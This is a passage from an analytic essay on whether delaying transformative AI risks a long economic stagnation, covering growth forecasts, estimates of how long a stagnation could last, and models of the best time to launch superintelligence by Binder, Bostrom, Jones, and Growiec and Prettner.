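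But these figures are weak evidence about a long deferral. They stop at 2050, before the world's population peaks in either of the main forecasts. They also cover only the United States, which can attract researchers from countries whose populations are already shrinking. And the economists surveyed were not asked about a world that had stopped AI on purpose. Even in the survey's slowest scenario, AI can, by 2030, do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.

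### Surveys of growth over a whole century

Climate economists need longer forecasts because the damage from warming depends on how rich people will be in 2100 and later. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) reported a preliminary mean forecast of 2.29% annual growth between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published the final version in 2018, with a median of 2.1% for output per person and a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

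Future economic growth is very uncertain. People in 2100 would be 2.8 times as rich as in 2010 if growth turned out one standard deviation below the preliminary mean, and 21 times as rich if it turned out one standard deviation above.

The survey also helps show how much the definition of stagnation matters. The table treats the preliminary forecasts as a bell curve.

| Average growth in output per person, 2010–2100 | Chance |
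|---|---|
| Below 0.1% a year | 3% |
| Below 0.5% a year | 6% |
| Below 1% a year | 13% |
| Below 1.6% a year | 27% |

The last row corresponds roughly to the point where MacAskill's slow category begins. The UN projects that the world's population will grow by an average of about 0.4% a year between 2010 and 2100, so growth of 1.6% per person means 2% in total. The survey's 27% is not far below his 35%, and its 3% for the strictest definition is within the Samotsvety range. MacAskill and his critics may therefore disagree less than it appears, because some of the gap between their estimates could come from imagining different rates of growth.

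An average over ninety years can also hide a stagnation that begins late. If output per person grew by 2% a year until 2070 and then stopped growing for the last thirty years, the average for the whole period would be 1.3%, which could be mistaken for slow growth throughout. A stagnation caused by a shrinking population would probably begin late in the century or after it, when this kind of forecast is least informative.

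### Projections from past growth

Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson projected growth from the historical record instead of asking experts. Their statistical model uses output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It treats each country's output per person as a shared global trend plus the country's gap from that trend, and lets both change slowly. The model can generate thousands of possible futures in which growth varies about as much as it has in the past. Pooling the countries makes the projections more precise than studying each one alone, but the range of outcomes after a hundred years is still very wide.

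Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, extended these projections to 2300 to estimate the damage done by carbon emissions. The researchers also surveyed economists about growth so that the projections would not depend on the statistical model alone. According to the appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, they cut off the extremes of the distribution because these became so wide over 100 to 300 years. This is sensible for calculating an average cost of carbon, which a few extremely rich futures could otherwise dominate, but it is less helpful for studying stagnation, because some of the lowest paths are the relevant ones.

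A more basic limitation is that the historical record covers 118 years, so it contains only one full century, and that century had the fastest growth in history. World population rose almost throughout. The model's estimates of how a century of growth might go wrong therefore rest on shorter disruptions, such as the Depression and the world wars. These don't show what happens when the number of researchers falls for several generations, or when governments forbid an important technology.

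Economic theory has a similar bias. Tom Davidson, who then studied AI and growth at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the field in 2021 and considered whether growth would stay steady, accelerate, or slow towards zero. The notes to What We Owe The Future explain that much of the literature sets aside the last two possibilities because economists designed their models to reproduce the steady growth of the industrial era. Such models will predict steady growth whether or not the conditions for it continue.

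Davidson also used the record of other research efforts to estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2100. His central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. If the chance of no such AI were 80%, the chance of stagnation would be 42% using MacAskill's conditional figure and 20% using Lifland's. Five years later, Davidson's estimate looks much too low, which suggests that even a careful forecast for the whole century can quickly go out of date.

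*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that long-range predictions about AI depend on beliefs about history as much as on technical facts. Its example is Henry Adams, an American historian who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and took this as a law of progress. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest the pace of technological change would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Predictions of stagnation can fail in the same way. Jones's plateau, for instance, depends on extending today's low fertility and the past century's diminishing returns far into the future.

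Century-long projections can still rule out some overconfident claims. They show that people who study growth would not be very surprised by a century of growth below 1% a year, but most would be very surprised by a century of growth near zero. The projections don't show whether holding back AI would cause either outcome.

### How long might it last?

MacAskill argued that the expected length of a stagnation is over a thousand years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it lasts 200 years and a 10% chance that it lasts 10,000. The average is

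0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years.

The less likely case accounts for 1,000 years of the average. If its probability were 5% instead of 10%, the average would be 690 years, and if it were 1%, the average would be about 300. The most likely length would still be 200 years either way. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of an extremely long stagnation, about which there is hardly any evidence.

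Lifland estimates that a stagnation would last 600 years on average, and he gives less than a 2% chance of one lasting 10,000 years or more. The disagreement about length is smaller than the one about whether stagnation will happen at all. Even a small chance of an extremely long stagnation still has a large effect on the average. A 2% chance of 10,000 years would account for 200 of Lifland's 600 years, and the other 98% of cases would average about 400 years.

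Multiplying the probability of stagnation by its length gives the expected number of years of stagnation. This is 413 years for MacAskill, whose overall probability is 35%, and 30 years for Lifland, whose probability is 5%, so MacAskill's figure is about fourteen times as large. If transformative AI never arrives, the figures are 614 and 150 years, and MacAskill's is only about four times as large. A civilization planning a permanent ban on transformative AI would therefore have reason to worry about stagnation even if it trusted Lifland's estimates more.

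The average length is a poor guide to the danger, though. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a stagnation of exactly 1,180 years would carry a 69% chance of existential catastrophe. In MacAskill's example the chance is only 26%, because nine times out of ten the stagnation ends after 200 years. The extreme case adds many years to the average, but because it has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, it can add at most 10 percentage points to the risk.

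If growth had the same chance of restarting in every century, a stagnation that lasted 600 years on average would have about a 15% chance of ending each century, and would almost never last 10,000 years. For a stagnation to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, the chance of a restart would have to stay below about 0.7% per century for a hundred centuries. Something would have to block recovery almost completely for the whole period, even as conditions changed, rather than just make it slow or difficult.

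### One country could be enough

The main reason to expect a shorter stagnation is that a single country could end it. If one society found a way to grow again, others could copy it or fall behind, as Mokyr argued about Europe. If each of 150 countries independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of restarting growth, the average wait for the first restart would be only about 67 years.

MacAskill replies that countries may not act independently, because they increasingly share one culture. If those 150 countries made their decisions as five blocs, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance, the average wait would be 2,000 years. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave several examples of countries acting alike without a world government to make them. Human cloning has been possible for some time, but every country has decided against it. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the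 genes of twin girls to resist HIV, there was a worldwide outcry, and China sent him to prison. MacAskill thinks China might have tolerated the practice without the outcry. He also recalled, incorrectly, that no country let researchers deliberately infect volunteers during the Covid pandemic to speed up vaccine trials. Britain ran such a trial in 2021, though it began after vaccines were already in use.

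These cases show that countries can share a taboo for a few decades, but they are much weaker evidence that a taboo could last thousands of years. Most countries also give up very little by not cloning humans, whereas a country that gave up growth would lose wealth and military power. Lifland puts the chance that the world becomes culturally uniform and stays that way for millennia below 5%. He adds that a stagnant world would lack the advanced technology that might let a government enforce uniformity, although cameras, databases and today's AI might be enough for a determined government.

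MacAskill largely agrees about the very long run. He thinks advanced AI could make a society's values permanent, but in What We Owe The Future he points out that a stagnant world would not have such AI. Its cultures would keep changing, and over many thousands of years one of them would restart growth. On his account, then, a uniform culture can prolong stagnation but is unlikely to make it permanent.

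Wealth might reduce the desire to restart growth. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, on standard estimates of how much extra money improves people's lives, an American earning $60,000 a year is two-thirds of the way to the best life that money can buy with present technology. People with less to gain from growth may be more cautious about technology they consider risky, so voters in rich countries could be content with stagnation. But most of the world is far poorer, and poor countries would gain much more by resuming growth.

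A stagnation caused by a ban on AI should be easier to end than one without a known cure. A country that broke the ban would not have to discover a new source of growth, because everyone would know which technology had been forbidden. MacAskill compares restrictions on AI to a dam, with pressure building behind it as the underlying technology improves and acceleration becomes easier. The comparison fits a world that is otherwise advancing, but in a stagnant world chips and algorithms would barely improve, so the pressure would stop rising. Whether the ban held would then depend on how close people had come to transformative AI before it was imposed, and on whether they still had the factories and skills to finish developing the technology.

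### When the population is too small

Population decline would make a restart harder. A country might be willing to grow and still have too few researchers to make much difference to the world's technology. A country of 50 million trying to replace the research effort of today's eight billion people through population growth alone would need about 500 years at 1% growth a year, or about 250 years at 2%. It could shorten this by training a larger share of its people as researchers, but probably not to a few decades.

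The country would also have little economic reason to start growing its population. MacAskill notes that a larger population would make it richer through new ideas only after hundreds of years. Parents and governments would need another reason to want more children. Religious groups with large families already have one, and Lifland argues that a few such cultures would be enough.

A uniform culture and population decline are not independent reasons to expect a long stagnation. Population decline lasts only if nearly every culture has few children, which is a kind of uniformity. If the world remains diverse, neither obstacle is likely to last. Someone who thinks each has a 10% chance of lasting for millennia should not add the two to get a 20% chance of a long stagnation.

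Population decline can't explain a 10,000-year stagnation by itself, because if the population shrank by 1% a year, nobody would be left after about 2,300 years. A stable population of a few hundred million could stagnate for a very long time, but it would need a culture that kept fertility near replacement the whole time.

### What history says about restarting

For most of history, stagnation was normal. Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, but growth at anything like today's rate began only about 250 years ago. If growth ended, a future society should have a much higher chance of restarting it in any given century than people before the industrial revolution had of starting it. They did not know that sustained growth was possible, while a future society would have libraries, schools and a working example to imitate. A restart may therefore not take the thousands of years that the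 historical record could suggest.

A large region can go without a useful and well-known technology for centuries, even if it was once a center of learning. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, according to the political scientist Ahmet Kuru, the largest libraries in Muslim societies had hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in Western Europe had fewer than a thousand. Historians disagree about when and how much science slowed in the Islamic world, but MacAskill's notes date a marked slowdown to some point between 1200 and 1400. Printing later spread quickly in Europe but hardly at all in the Ottoman Empire. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 copies of books and European presses about a billion. The Ottoman Empire's slow adoption of printing did not stop progress elsewhere, which supports the view that a lasting global stagnation requires nearly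 every region to stagnate at the same time.

Tasmania is a more extreme case. Its people's tools were as complex as those on the Australian mainland until rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago. They gradually stopped making bone tools, which were gone by about 3,500 years ago, and gave up fish, which had once been a major food. When James Cook's crew offered them some in 1777, they reacted with disgust. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the change to a population too small and isolated to keep complicated skills alive, although other researchers think Tasmanians may have had good reasons to prefer other food and tools.

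If Henrich is right about Tasmania, technology can decline for thousands of years without recovering. But Tasmania had only a few thousand people, who passed on their skills without writing. Even the fastest projected fall in world population would take centuries to bring humanity near that size. Tasmania is therefore a better guide to what might happen to isolated survivors of a catastrophe than to a world where hundreds of millions of people can still share written knowledge.

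### Recovery after a collapse

A catastrophe could also end growth suddenly. MacAskill estimates around a 1% chance that one sends humanity back to preindustrial technology this century. With the natural resources now available, he thinks the chance of recovering would be at least 95%. Together, these estimates imply at most about a 0.05% chance of a collapse this century from which humanity never recovers.

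His estimate of recovery falls below 90% if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Most countries industrialised with coal, though a few, such as Brazil and Argentina, relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas. There is still plenty of coal near the surface. In 2010, these reserves contained about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than people obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980.

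A long stagnation could use up the easily accessible coal. Making steel and cement without coal is still difficult, and MacAskill expects that cheap replacements would require further technological progress. If progress stopped first, people might go on burning coal for centuries. Survivors of a later collapse would then have less fuel for a second industrial revolution than survivors of a collapse today. The effect is modest on his figures, since he seems to consider recovery much more likely than not even without that coal.

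Lifland thinks repeated catastrophes are the most plausible way for stagnation to last for millennia. One collapse would be evidence that civilization is fragile, and MacAskill illustrates this with a calculation. If you are 90% confident that a civilization with today's technology has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century, and 10% confident that the chance is 40%, your overall estimate is about 5%. If civilization then collapses, the probability that the 40% figure is correct rises from 10% to 82% by Bayes' theorem. Once people have rebuilt today's technology, the chance of another collapse within a century is about 33%. MacAskill adds that more realistic assumptions would produce a smaller increase.

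Even the pessimistic view in this example would rarely produce 10,000 years of interrupted growth. Suppose each recovery took 1,000 years and each rebuilt civilization had a 40% chance of collapsing before it reached safety. An interruption that long would require nine more collapses in a row after the first, which has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening. For the sequence to be reasonably likely, at 39%, the chance of another collapse would have to be about 90% each time. Permanent failure would also be a serious possibility over that many collapses. If each recovery had a 95% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten failed.

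## How long can a delay last before waiting adds more risk than it removes?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He was comparing that gain with the time lost, and if humanity has at least a billion years ahead of it, ten million years is at most 1% of that time. He expected that people could change the timing of technology only by years or decades, and he never proposed waiting millions of years.

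The comparison holds only if one percentage point is the net reduction in risk, after subtracting the risk that waiting adds. Ten million years of waiting would add less than one percentage point only if the annual risk stayed below about one in a billion. Ord's estimate for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers is about a thousand times higher. At that rate, the added risk would cancel the gain after ten thousand years, and at 0.1% a year it would do so after ten years.

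### The best time to stop waiting

Bostrom credits the simplest model of this choice to Binder (2021). In the model, people can build a superintelligence whenever they like. If it is aligned, meaning it has the right goals, it ends all other dangers and humanity achieves its potential, but if it is misaligned, everyone dies. Until people build it, they face a constant hazard rate δ from everything else.

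Let p(t) be the chance that a superintelligence built at time t is aligned. Humanity also has to survive until then, so the overall chance of success is

P(t) = e^(−δt) p(t).

Differentiating gives

P′(t) = e^(−δt) [p′(t) − δp(t)].

Waiting is worthwhile as long as p′/p, the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success, exceeds δ, the background hazard. If the chance of success is 80% and a year of safety research would raise it to 82%, the proportional gain is 2.5%, so it is worth waiting that year if other dangers add less than 2.5% risk.

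Now suppose that the transition risk, q = 1 − p, starts at q₀ and falls at a steady rate λ (unrelated to the λ in Jones's formula). Then p′ = λq, and the best time to launch comes when λq = δ(1 − q), or

q = δ/(δ + λ).

The wait until then is (1/λ) ln(q₀/q), using this value of q.

With λ at 10% a year and δ at 0.1% a year, people should launch when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. If it starts at 20%, that takes about 30 years. If δ is 1% a year, they should launch when the risk has fallen to about 9%, after 8 years. The table adds two lower hazard rates and shows how long people could wait before their chance of success fell back to the 80% they would have had by launching immediately.

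| Background hazard | Launch when transition risk falls to | Best wait | Wait that cancels the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 9% | 8 years | 19 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 30 years | 223 years |
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 53 years | 2,200 years |
| 1 in 870,000 a year (natural dangers only) | 0.001% | 98 years | 194,000 years |

If waiting carries a 0.1% risk per year, each year of delay beyond the thirtieth adds more risk than it removes, but the delay as a whole is still better than no delay for almost two more centuries. Launching too early lowers the chance of success more than launching too late by the same number of years. The chance is about 94% after either 15 or 60 years, compared with 96% after 30, the best time.

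These figures depend heavily on λ, which nobody has measured. A steady 10% a year is also optimistic for a wait of several decades, because researchers will probably solve the easier safety problems first. And following the rule can end a delay too early if safety research is slow now but a breakthrough is likely in twenty years.

People may also disagree about δ. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own hazard at 1% a year, even if the hazard for humanity is only 0.1%. It would then launch once the transition risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. If a newly published safety technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, such a government might launch at once, so better safety research could lead it to launch too early.

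### Adding stagnation to the model

Nobody has estimated how fast a delay would turn into permanent stagnation, so the numbers here are only illustrations. Suppose that in every year of waiting there is a chance κ that people lose the ability or the will to build the technology, and never regain it. If that is as bad as extinction, κ works exactly like extra background hazard, and people should launch when

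q = (δ + κ)/(δ + κ + λ).

If κ is 0.4% a year, the cumulative chance over 30 years is 11%. With δ at 0.1% and λ at 10%, the launch threshold rises from 1% to about 5%, and the optimal wait falls from 30 years to 14.

Equating permanent stagnation with extinction probably overstates the loss, because people would still be alive and might live well. If their future were worth half as much as success, the best wait would be about 19 years. If the stagnation eventually ended, the main harm would be the danger people faced during it. At a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, a stagnation lasting 600 years, Lifland's average, would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe. A 1% yearly chance of falling into such a stagnation would therefore add about 0.45 percentage points to the yearly hazard.

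The value of κ would also change over time. Falling population adds almost nothing to it in the first few decades, but a pause could outlast its purpose in that time. For a wait of about 30 years, the chance that the pause becomes permanent therefore matters much more than the birth rate.

Stagnation could also lower λ by slowing safety research. The next table keeps the background hazard at 0.1% a year and the starting transition risk at 20%, and sets κ to zero.

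| Yearly fall in transition risk (λ) | Launch when it reaches | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 5% | 2% | 46 years | 94% |
| 2% | 5% | 72 years | 89% |
| 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 36 years | 80% |
| 0.4% or less | 20% or more | None | 80% |

As safety research slows, the best wait at first gets longer, because people need more time to reach an acceptable risk. Once progress falls below about 1% a year, the best wait gets shorter again. At 0.4% a year or less, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes, so the best choice is to launch immediately and accept a 20% chance of extinction.

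A slow decline in the number of researchers would make little difference if safety research started out fast. If λ began at 10% and shrank by 1% of its value each year, the best wait would be about 31 years instead of 30. But the two effects of stagnation can be much stronger together than apart. The best wait is 14 years with κ at 0.4% alone and 72 years with λ at 2% alone, but zero with both.

A launch at 20% risk makes sense only because nothing else in the model can end the background hazard. Under a constant hazard, any launch with some chance of success is better than waiting forever. If the hazard instead fell by 1% of its value each year, as in the earlier example, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence. In that case, if the transition risk stayed at 20% and people could flourish without the technology, they should never build it. So when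 safety research has stalled, whether to launch now or never depends on whether the world can become safe by other means. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety comes from growth, which suggests that a stagnant world could not become safe.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper has a different aim from his 2003 argument. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone now alive, but the loss of future generations does not count.

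He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone then increases expected lifespan if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

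When people can also choose the timing, the yearly death rate takes over the role of the background hazard. It is 1/40, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% in the earlier example. Bostrom finds that expected lifespan is greatest if people launch when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, and people should wait three and a half months. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, they should wait 30 years. Both answers use the same facts about the technology, so the difference comes almost entirely from whose interests count.

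Longer waits are sometimes best in his model. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is almost nine years, and people launch with a 32% chance that everyone dies. If they also discount future years of life by 3% a year, the wait rises to 15 years, because distant centuries then count for little. If life after the launch is twice as good as life before, the wait falls to about six years. In most of his cases, the best choice is to launch immediately or wait less than ten years. He finds long waits only when the risk starts very high and safety research is fairly slow but still useful. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

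Bostrom wants a pause to come just before full deployment, because researchers can learn only so much about a system that doesn't exist yet. Once it does, he expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He also models replacing a fixed launch date with safety tests, so that developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests in his model are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

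Better medicine would allow a much longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks they might prefer to wait fifty years, because most of them would still be alive. A ban that permitted narrow AI for medical research could therefore make people more willing to accept a long delay. Individuals would still disagree, because the old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting, while healthy young people have more time to wait for a safer system.

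### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that people can freely choose the launch date, but he warns that real attempts to delay AI could go wrong in many ways. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. If it exempted national security, the research might move into secret military programmes. A pause could also cause a recession, and people who expected no growth might fight harder over what already exists. During the pause, people would remain exposed to dangers from existing AI that better AI might have reduced.

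The pause could also become a permanent ban. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, they postpone it. This can happen even if everyone is consistent. Suppose the decision always belongs to healthy middle-aged people, who can expect to live for decades. Each group has a good reason to wait twenty years, but by then a new group of the same age has taken over, with the same reason to wait another twenty.

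Competition would normally keep a pause from becoming permanent. If the leading company pauses to do extra safety work, the pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive for that reason, though he notes that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of each other. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. A pause is most likely to become permanent under a strictly enforced international ban, because no rival is left outside it.

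In the earlier model, the company's pause has a κ close to zero, and the international ban has the highest κ. But the ban is the only one of the three that could reliably last for 30 years. A shorter pause may end before the risk has fallen far. If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, six months of extra work reduces it only to about 19%, unless the pause comes when safety progress is unusually fast.

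### Leaving out future generations

Most criticism of the paper concerns whose interests it counts. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out the future generations his earlier work did much to defend. In the online version of his paper, Bostrom says that other factors matter too, but that his analysis of them "might never get done". Häggström anticipates this kind of defence, arguing that researchers are responsible for what they publish first because policymakers may act on it before the rest appears.

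Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model represents even people alive today. It measures how long and how well they live, but many also care what happens after their deaths. Bostrom does consider concern for others, and suggests that old people's wishes for their grandchildren and young people's wishes for their grandparents roughly cancel out, but this covers only people who already exist. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

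The objection about future people seems like a good reason not to use the model to set policy. The same reasoning could have justified any earlier generation in risking extinction for a small chance of immortality, and nobody alive today would be glad if one had taken that risk. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, although a superintelligence that kept people alive under permanent oppression could be worse. But Bostrom is entitled to study one moral view at a time, and he says his results don't support any particular policy.

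The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects the special weight that Häggström and the younger Bostrom give to the distant future. It traces that weight to Bostrom's 2003 argument and opposes using it as a reason to treat AI differently from other policy questions. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in a thousand years. This suggests that voters give future people less weight, but it doesn't show that they give them none. Many countries, for example, plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries.

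Someone who finds both views partly convincing can give half the weight to the lifespans of people alive today and half to humanity's survival, with a full success counting equally on each view. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1%, the best wait is about six and a half years, and the risk at launch is about 10%. Even moderate concern for future generations therefore lengthens the best wait from months to years, but it doesn't justify waiting for centuries.

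### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

Wealth is another possible reason to hurry. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposed that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carried a 1% chance of extinction. The best choice depends on γ, which in the growth-and-risk model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one in three chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, wealth can improve life only up to a limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%.

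Jones also considered AI that carries all of its risk at launch. The table shows the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching.

| What successful AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

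At γ = 2, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", since both change people's chances of being alive. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on longevity and shows how much his 97% depends on superintelligence curing ageing, because wealth alone would justify only a small risk for a cautious society.

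Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, seem to reach a much more cautious conclusion. They compare growth of 30% a year after AI takes over the economy with 1.75% a year otherwise, and discount future wellbeing by 3% a year. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is about 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. They prefer values of γ above 1 and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

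The gap between 0.001% and Jones's 4.9% comes mostly from the papers' different assumptions about how much people value life today. Jones uses evidence that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of consumption. The results in Growiec and Prettner imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. If γ is 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, so hardly any gain could justify risking it. Putting Jones's figure of six into Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 to about 8%, fairly close to his 4.9%. Both papers still support accepting only a small risk for the sake of wealth when γ is 2.

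Growiec and Prettner's formula also shows how much the economic loss from stagnation matters, apart from any danger it adds. They acknowledge that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could push growth without transformative AI below 1.75%. If growth fell to zero immediately, the acceptable risk in the last example would rise from 8% to 13%. The increase is substantial, but even complete stagnation wouldn't justify a 20% chance of extinction on economic grounds alone.

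These cutoffs are for deciding whether to launch at all, and the best time to launch usually comes after a cutoff is met. A 4% risk may be acceptable compared with never having the technology, but if another five years would cut it to 2%, waiting may be better. Jones says that delay can be optimal while the risk is still falling, and that his calculations apply once it can't fall further. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that pausing was best in some cases.

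Discounting can also hide the harm to later generations. With γ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth, provided the extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. Few people who care about humanity's survival would agree. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the people who decide, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, may be much more willing to take existential risks than the public is.

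### Waiting once existential risk is low

The objection to waiting is much weaker if the delay begins after existential risk has become very low, as MacAskill and Ord propose for the long reflection. If only natural dangers remained, ten thousand years of reflection would be worthwhile as long as it raised the expected value of the future by at least 1.2%. A gain that large seems plausible if the reflection corrected a moral error as serious as slavery. If the risk were 0.1% a century, the gain would have to be about 10.5%. At 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive the delay.

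A million-year delay is harder to defend. Natural dangers alone would create a 68% chance of catastrophe over that time. To keep the chance below 1%, people would have to cut the annual risk below one in 100 million, for example by learning to deflect large asteroids and feed everyone after a supervolcanic eruption. They would need to develop most of that technology before the reflection began, or keep doing research during it.

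Even if existential risk is low, the wait might never end, as Hanson fears. If society had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of permanently giving up on ending the reflection, the chance over ten thousand years would be 9.5%, about eight times the risk from natural dangers. The loss would be smaller than extinction if people continued to live well, but society would still need a safeguard against it, such as independent communities that could reopen the question.

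A ban on advanced AI that began today would start from a higher risk than this. Its supporters would first have to reduce the human-made dangers without help from the banned AI.
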